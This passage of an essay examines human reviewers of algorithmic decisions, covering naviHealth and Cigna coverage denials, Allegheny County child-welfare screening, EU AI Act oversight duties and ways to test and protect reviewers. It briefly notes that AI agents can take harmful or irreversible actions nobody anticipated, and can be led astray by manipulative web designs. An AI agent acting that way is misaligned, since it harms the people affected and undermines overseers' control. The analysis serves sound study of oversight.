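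Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, said naviHealth's physicians typically had little information about the patients he called about. Yet he often persuaded them to approve care, so they apparently had real authority, at least when someone who knew the patient argued the case.

The company may have made such arguments harder. AJMC's *Insurers' AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny*, which covers the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), reports that naviHealth's coordinators had instructions not to tell care providers over the phone how and why decisions were made. A doctor who doesn't know the reason for a denial has trouble showing that the reason is wrong.

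Former staff described distress, but they said little about fearing blame for mistakes. One chart reviewer felt like part of a machine "grinding out savings". Lynch found it hard to meet the eyes of patients who knew her visit meant a denial was coming. Some relatives screamed at her, and she got used to telling them she was only a messenger. Their distress is closer to moral injury than to burnout, because they believed they were taking part in something wrong.

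The naviHealth case also reverses the order of the argument that strain leads reviewers to approve routinely. Pressure seems to have led people there to go along with the prediction even when they doubted it, and doing so distressed them. The case manager with 27 patients, for example, doubted the 17-day prediction as soon as it appeared. If case managers held back from requesting extensions they thought justified, as the former employees said, they were making defensive decisions in the strict sense, which are hard to document outside a laboratory.

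However, this evidence comes from a small number of former employees, most of them anonymous and one of whom had been fired. Nobody measured burnout among the rest of the staff. Several interviewees thought the algorithm was helpful and objected only to how managers used it, and one supported it because patients usually want to go home sooner.

On November 8, 2023, naviHealth managers told another group of clinicians, who reviewed requests to admit patients to rehabilitation, that they could use more discretion. The change could have been a useful test of how discretion affects reviewers. Until then, these clinicians had to pass certain requests straight to a physician, including most of those from people who lived permanently in nursing homes. A current and a former employee said the physicians almost always refused these requests, but naviHealth disputed this. The company attributed the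 change to an internal review and denied any link to growing federal scrutiny.

The clinicians thus gained authority while doing much the same job. Surveying their exhaustion before and after the change would have come close to testing whether authority relieves strain, but Ross and Herman could report only one employee's reaction. That employee was mostly bewildered that managers had loosened the rules so suddenly.

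### Signing denials in batches

Doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, had far less time and information. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether the company covers the test or treatment for the diagnosis on the claim. If it does, the software approves payment. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial.

According to internal documents that ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum, these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. At the average speed, this would have taken about 40 hours, or roughly an hour each working day.

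Cigna allowed much more time for some other decisions. A later ProPublica story, republished by the campaign group PNHP, reports that the company's dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorization, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. Medical directors complained that even that was too little time to do a good job. At four minutes each, the 121,000 claims would have taken more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

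Former employees said the doctors signed these denials without seeing the patient's records. Doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who spent four minutes on a single file could have signed 200 denials in that time, so a careful doctor would have looked very slow on the scorecard. ProPublica did not report that Cigna punished anyone for refusing to sign.

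Cigna disputes much of this account. In a public statement, it describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that involves no AI. The company says it uses the system for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims the system checks and gives its doctors no incentive to deny the others. Patients have already been treated by the time their claims are checked, and their doctors can resubmit a claim with a different code. Cigna also says medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed them.

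The speed alone does not prove that the denials were wrong. If Cigna covers a vitamin D test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists none of them, the policy requires a denial, and a doctor who studied the claim for an hour might reach the same result. Such a doctor would have nothing to add, like the ideal operator who received the alert at the cheese factory. So even a very low override rate would not show that Cigna's doctors had been careless.

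But some mistakes were visible only in the file. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and a vitamin D test confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the records and found the test justified. Reviewers needed the file to catch this mistake, but access to it did not ensure that they would.

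PxDx could also pay a claim without anyone's approval, but it needed a doctor's signature to refuse one. A doctor's name was therefore on the letter when the system wrongly refused a claim, while no one's name was attached to a claim it wrongly paid. NaviHealth's rules had a similar effect, because only a physician could issue a denial.

### Who took the blame?

ProPublica named the Cigna medical director who had signed van Terheyden's letter, along with two other Cigna doctors, and published the number of claims each had denied. At naviHealth, case managers faced angry families in person. An employee who phoned rehabilitation facilities with denials recalled telling them, "It's what they're making us do".

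Patients have sued the companies. The lawsuit against Cigna, filed in July 2023, alleges that Cigna's policies promised a decision by a medical director and that no medical director was really involved. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found no genuine dispute that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that the judge allowed the case to proceed on claims of unfair competition and of a breach of Cigna's duties to its members. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and noted that the judge had dismissed every plaintiff's claim for the unpaid benefits themselves.

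By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025, a judge let them pursue their claim that the company broke its own promises about how it would decide on coverage, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of the insurers in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. In March 2026, another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's. NaviHealth changed its name to Home &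 Community Care in 2024.

The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, and that motions to certify a class were still to come. Neither case had reached trial. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

Both lawsuits now depend largely on how the companies reached their decisions. The plaintiffs use the reviewers' lack of control as evidence against the companies, because the companies had promised their customers a real review. In a moral crumple zone, people would blame the reviewers instead.

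The companies' public statements emphasize the role of human reviewers. UnitedHealth says that medical directors decide on coverage, and Cigna says that its medical directors review mismatched claims. If the public believes this, a wrongful denial looks like a doctor's misjudgment, and the software keeps its reputation. This is close to the protection Elish described, although neither company has openly blamed its doctors in these statements. The reviewers also haven't suffered anything like what happened to the subpostmasters in the Horizon scandal.

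Politicians have also directed their criticism at the insurers. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) repeated its finding that insurers had refused admission to rehabilitation facilities far more often than other types of treatment.

These two cases only partly support the first step of the argument, that blame falls on the reviewer. The reviewers faced anger and unwelcome publicity, but the formal accusations were against their employers. The one documented dismissal followed missed targets and late paperwork, and nobody accused Lynch of letting a wrong decision through.

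### Call workers who corrected the score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible child abuse or neglect, which means opening an investigation. Software gives each report a risk score and marks the highest-scoring ones as mandatory screen-ins. For a time, the software miscalculated some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones and examined what the workers decided. The accidental errors made it possible to study how workers responded to wrong scores in real decisions, without planting any errors.

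The workers sometimes went against the score, screening in around 30% of the reports with the lowest scores. They were also more likely to override a "mandatory" label when the correct score would not have produced one. When the software had underestimated a case by more than 12 points, workers still screened it in as often as they did cases marked mandatory, so the error seems to have made little difference to those children.

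A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes this to the workers' autonomy. The software had miscalculated inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, but the workers had access to the correct information in the county's data systems. They could see when a family had a serious history that the score did not reflect, and they were free to act on it.

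The workers were less good at correcting scores that were too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found no comparably clear pattern for these overestimates, except among cases with the very highest scores. One possible reason is that workers wanted to avoid blame. If a worker closes a report and the child is later hurt, people will ask why, whereas an unnecessary investigation rarely makes the news. But workers would also correct the low scores and leave the high ones alone if they simply thought it worse to miss an abused child than to investigate an innocent family, and their decisions alone can't show which motive they had.

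The table compares the three groups.

| | naviHealth case managers | Cigna doctors using PxDx | Allegheny call workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 27 to 40 patients at a time | 1.2 seconds on average | Not measured |
| Information | Medical records and contact with patients | The claim, without the patient's file | The score and the county's records |
| Price of an override | A worse score against the 1% target, and possible discipline | No reported penalty, but slower figures on the scorecard | Not measured, though workers could override even "mandatory" cases |
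| Who took the blame | Families confronted staff, and patients sued the company | The press named doctors, and patients sued the company | No known case |

At naviHealth, case managers knew their patients but faced consequences for acting on what they knew. Cigna's doctors could refuse to sign but had little information to base a refusal on. The call workers had both information and discretion, and they corrected many serious errors. These cases fit the view that effective oversight requires both, but they can't establish it because the three workplaces differ in so many other ways. Targets like naviHealth's might have changed the call workers' decisions too.

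The type of error may also matter. A call worker could compare the score with the family's records and see a contradiction, but a naviHealth case manager could not look up how long a patient ought to stay, because nobody knows that in advance. She could point to an infection or an unhealed wound, but her manager could always reply that similar patients had gone home by then. One naviHealth training document suggested making the same argument to nursing homes that objected, by asking "Why would this patient be any different?"

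### How typical are these cases?

Journalists and lawyers usually learn about a system because someone has complained about it. If a bank's reviewers can overturn the software freely and work reasonable hours, nobody has a reason to leak documents. The known cases are therefore likely to be worse than average. The Allegheny study may be less affected by this bias because it analysed decisions across a whole office, but researchers could do it only because the software had failed.

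Records from leaks and lawsuits also seldom include any measure of strain. They contain counts of denials, seconds and days because those cost money or break rules. The employees who talk to reporters are probably among the most unhappy. Those who found the targets reasonable, or who were too exhausted to care, would be less likely to come forward.

Even the error rate is hard to establish. The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, which, as HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. But the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true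 error rate, but the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal. The true share of wrongful denials is therefore almost entirely unknown.

If most of the predictions were about right, case managers who followed them were often making the correct decision under unpleasant pressure, but if most were too short, they were helping to send home patients who needed care. An insurer could find out which was true by having independent clinicians reassess a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that it did not even know how often its physicians denied the requests its staff had to pass on to them.

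## What would bring a reviewer's authority into line with the blame?

A reviewer needs time, independent information and protection for reasonable overrides, and her employer has to answer for the errors she still can't catch. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require some employers to give reviewers training and authority, but it largely leaves open who takes the blame. The evidence for most of these remedies is indirect, because researchers have rarely tested them on people who review AI decisions for a living.

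### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring, so the bank's loan software would fall under them. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Sterz and colleagues see their own conditions for effective oversight reflected in this list.

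The European Commission's *Article 26* concerns deployers, the organisations that use the system. The bank would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. But Article 26 doesn't define support, limit caseloads or forbid employers from penalising reviewers for overriding the system. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The bank could give a reviewer a training course, a "reject" button and 30 seconds for each application, and argue that it had complied.

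Two other parts of Article 26 could help a reviewer after something goes wrong. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which might show what the system recommended and when. Six months is short for a loan that may take years to go bad, though banks must also follow the record-keeping rules in financial law. Deployers must also suspend a system, and tell the provider and the authorities, if they have reason to think it presents certain serious risks. That duty falls on the bank, so the reviewer still needs someone senior to listen to her.

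None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The regulation also exempts systems put on the market before the new dates unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. If the bank buys its software in 2026 and the design never changes significantly, the rules on oversight may never apply to it.

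The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already restricts decisions with serious effects on a person if they rest solely on automated processing. Under regulators' guidance, a human reviewer's involvement counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely passes on the software's result, the decision still counts as automated. This gives the bank a reason to grant her real authority, but the rule exists to protect applicants and doesn't stop the bank from blaming her.

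A newer law comes closer to addressing her working conditions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) covers work that people get through digital platforms, such as app-based deliveries. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety and health agency, platforms should have enough staff to oversee their automated decisions, with the right to override them. The National Law Review adds that platforms must evaluate the effects of such decisions at least every two years. The AI Act has no comparable rule on staffing, so a platform that gave one person thousands of decisions to check would find it harder to defend itself than a bank would.

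### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

A law that requires a human reviewer can give an organisation someone to blame. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and policies on particular tools. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions based on facial recognition. Green argues that these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, when most research suggests they can't reliably. As a result, the policies make faulty systems look safe and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose them to the staff who operate them.

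One of his examples is from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline, which makes this a rare documented case of an employer's response to such an error. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system.

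Officials can also use the reviewer to defend a system from criticism. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for allocating help to jobseekers as objective and precise. When people raised concerns, the service called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

Courts can give reviewers instructions that are impossible to follow. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. A judge can err either by relying on a bad score or by ignoring a good one.

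Green's case is stronger on blame than on reviewers' ability. The call workers in Allegheny County corrected many serious errors, so people can oversee an algorithm in favourable conditions. His survey covers what policies prescribe, not how often organisations blame their staff. But his argument about blame would hold even if reviewers were good at their jobs. He warns that effective review could make an unjust system harder to challenge, because its owners could point to the quality of their checks.

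He therefore wants public agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it. An agency would have to test the arrangement on members of the public and then on the staff who would use it, publish the results and seek democratic approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar process for surveillance technology, which the city council can reject. After a harmful decision, people would then ask whether the agency should have adopted the algorithm, as well as whether the reviewer had been careful. A financial regulator could ask a bank for the same evidence.

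### Can a regulator test whether oversight works?

A duty to provide effective oversight protects reviewers only if someone can tell when an employer has failed to meet it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button, or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice errors and override them correctly.

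Checklists take little effort, but an employer can pass one without making oversight effective. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for companies that hire with AI. One is who is responsible for oversight, with the developer or the recruiter suggested as possible answers. A company could answer "the recruiter" without considering whether the recruiter has time to read the applications. The checklist would then record who will take the blame, but not whether that person has any control.

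Measuring performance would give better evidence. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that the bank's employee catches at least 80% of a certain kind of error. If she caught exactly 80%, she would catch 14 planted errors in a row only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044), so a perfect score on 14 would be enough. A test that allowed one miss would need 22 planted errors. If the bank planted one error in every 100 applications, the shorter test would take 1,400 applications.

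This would have to happen under her normal caseload and on her normal screen. If she and a diligent colleague both failed, the fault would probably lie in the job.

Langer and colleagues acknowledge that problems remain. Testing takes money and expertise, results from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody knows how often to repeat a test after the software or the staff change. Some errors have no agreed definition, because people disagree about what makes a decision fair. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by testing performance when a checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that until concrete standards exist, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choices afterwards. So Green's objection has an answer in principle, but regulators don't yet have the tools to apply it.

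### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The table sets out the main proposals, the part of the argument about reviewers that each addresses, and the evidence for it.

| Remedy | What it should change | Best evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower caseload | Strain and hasty approval | Surveys link high demands to burnout, and silent approvals grew with volume at a software company | It costs money or leaves some decisions unreviewed |
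| Protected right to override or stop | Control and defensive approval | Accountability did less harm to people with autonomy in two surveys | More mistaken overrides |
| Independent information | Control | Call workers in Allegheny used county records to correct scores | It takes time to read |
| Feedback on overrides | Control, through better judgment | Tutors complained when they had none | Many outcomes never become known |
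| Planted errors for training | Alertness and skill | Mostly proposals | Managers may use the results against staff |
| Judging process, not outcome | Blame and strain | Laboratory experiments | Staff may follow a bad procedure |
| Reporting without punishment | Blame | One hospital kept explanations away from managers | It could shield carelessness |
| Liability for deployers or developers | Blame | Court cases, but no measurements of reviewers | Less personal reason to take care |

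Better information helps only if it is the right kind. Green cites experiments in which explanations of an algorithm's recommendations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, in one case even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. The Allegheny workers instead had a separate source of information that could contradict the score. For the bank employee, the equivalent would be the applicant's pay slips and repayment history, and enough time to read them.

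Training has similar limits. The AI Act calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. He finds more promise in asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the system's recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends this, partly because it leaves a record. If an employee wrote "approve" and then was persuaded to refuse by the software's recommendation, the record would show that it had influenced her. Her manager could also use the record to accuse her of giving up a correct judgment, so its value to her depends on who may see it.

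Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI gradually weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires. They propose breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and an end to productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They also suggest planting known errors and treating a missed one as a reason for a break or more training. The bank would already know the right answer in these cases, so it could give the employee quick feedback, which real loans can't provide.

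However, an employer can turn the same test into surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers might use the data in performance reviews, and that a measure can lose its value once people aim for it. An employee who knows that each missed error will lower her score may learn to recognise the planted ones and neglect the rest. The bank could reduce this risk by showing her results only to her and reporting her team's average. Their position paper draws on research in other settings and doesn't test the proposals together. Passi also worked on two of the studies of developers and hospital staff discussed earlier.

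Letting a reviewer report her own errors without punishment would serve the bank's interests as well as hers. Article 26 will require deployers to report serious incidents, and the reviewer is often best placed to notice one. If the bank disciplines her for an error she reports, it will probably hear about fewer errors. It could promise not to punish honest mistakes she reports promptly, and still discipline her if she approved a whole day's files without opening them.

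A right to stop the system is most useful when the same mistake affects many people. Suppose the employee discovers that the software has misread the income of every self-employed applicant. She can reject each result that reaches her, but other reviewers will go on confirming the rest. If she had the right to stop the system, she could send all those applications for manual review until someone investigated. Stopping it would be expensive if she were wrong, so she would need a clear assurance that a reasonable false alarm would not count against her.

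### Does workplace health law already cover the strain?

EU employers have a general duty to protect their workers' health under Directive 89/391/EEC, the main European law on safety at work. That duty doesn't depend on the AI Act's timetable, and it should give an overworked reviewer some protection now, because heavy demands and low control are among the better-documented causes of burnout. Specialists call these psychosocial risks, meaning features of how work is organised that can damage mental health.

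The rules on AI add little specific to reviewers. The platform directive refers to Directive 89/391/EEC, as EU-OSHA notes, but it mainly aims to protect the people whom platforms manage by algorithm, such as couriers. Article 14 of the AI Act presents oversight as a way to reduce the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but does not mention that the job might harm the overseer. Technical standards could fill part of this gap. Langer and colleagues mention a maximum duration for oversight tasks as one requirement a checklist might include.

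Even good health rules would leave much of the problem unsolved. An inspector can more easily count the applications the bank employee reviews in an hour than prove that blame keeps the employee awake. The bank could satisfy the inspector by halving the caseload, which would leave the employee less tired, and still punish her for errors that no one could have seen.

Article 2(11) of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets countries keep or introduce rules that protect workers better than the Act does when employers use AI, and encourage collective agreements that do the same. A union could therefore try to negotiate a limit on caseloads or a ban on disciplining staff for reasonable overrides.

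### How much protection is too much?

Giving a reviewer more authority also gives her more chances to make mistakes. Green cites several studies in which people's overrides made decisions worse overall. In American courts, judges have often overridden risk scores in punitive and racially biased ways. A bank that protected every override would also protect a prejudiced employee's.

The override formula from earlier shows how to balance the incentives. The employee overrides when p, her estimate of the chance of a mistake, exceeds (O + c) / (F + O), where F is the blame for wrongly following, O the blame for wrongly overriding and c the trouble of overriding. If both kinds of wrong decision are equally bad, the bank wants her to override whenever a mistake is more likely than not. Setting the threshold at one half gives:

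F = O + 2c

The two penalties should be equal if overriding takes no effort, but if it requires paperwork, the penalty for a mistaken override should be lower to compensate. The next table applies this to the same 1,000 invented applications, with c set to 2.

| Arrangement | F | O | She overrides if p exceeds | Mistakes she lets through | Correct recommendations she overturns | Total wrong decisions |
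|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides are risky | 10 | 30 | 0.80 | 56 | 2 | 58 |
| Overrides are completely protected | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 18 | 44 | 62 |
| No blame for anything | 0 | 0 | Never | 74 | 0 | 74 |
| Balanced | 10 | 6 | 0.50 | 38 | 14 | 52 |

Protecting the reviewer only when she overrides leads her to overturn many correct recommendations, because she still fears blame for following a wrong one. Removing all blame gives the worst result in this example, since overriding takes effort and she gains nothing from it. Real reviewers often care about applicants, so they would probably do better. Still, the example shows why a bank should be wary of removing accountability altogether.

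Process accountability is one solution. If the bank judged the employee only on how she reviewed each file, and itself bore the cost of errors that a careful reviewer would miss, she would still have a reason to take care. The bank would have a reason to buy better software and give her time to use her judgment.

Moving liability to the bank could still take away authority that reviewers need. If the bank has to pay for every wrongful decision, it may watch its reviewers more closely or require a manager's approval for each override. Making the developer liable for hidden faults would give the company best able to fix them a reason to do so. But the developer would probably argue that the bank had ignored its instructions, and the dispute could return to what the reviewer did.

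Intervening also takes effort. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who supervised AI agents on websites with "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make. The paper reports that human supervision helped to avoid these traps, but it also increased mental effort and drew people's attention to the path the agent had chosen, so they became less aware of the manipulation. Giving the bank employee more chances to intervene could improve some of her decisions but leave her more tired.

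### When is a review post not worth keeping?

Some review roles may give an organisation legal cover without giving anyone useful control. Green proposes basing the amount of human judgment on how far the algorithm can be trusted and how much discretion the decision requires.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | Only people |
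| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

He thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse when a reliable algorithm applies a clear rule. A reviewer who signs such decisions all day adds little except someone to blame. Abolishing her post would make it clear that the organisation is responsible, but she would lose her job and could no longer catch anything unusual.

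For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues instead want organisations to give overseers better support, because agents can take harmful or irreversible actions that no one anticipated in testing. They reject the idea that better-trained AI will soon make human oversight unnecessary. Their argument applies best to work with unpredictable failures, while Green's case for automation applies to narrow decisions with stable rules. Lending may include both kinds of work, since checking whether an applicant meets a minimum age takes no discretion but judging an irregular income does.

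Suppose the bank has one employee to review 1,000 applications in an eight-hour day. She has about 29 seconds for each. Giving every application ten minutes would take 21 reviewers. Alternatively, she could examine 48 difficult cases properly, and the bank could admit that no person had reviewed the other 952. The GDPR allows fully automated decisions of this importance only in limited circumstances, such as with the applicant's explicit consent, and the applicant can then ask for a person to intervene. The bank would need enough staff to handle those requests.
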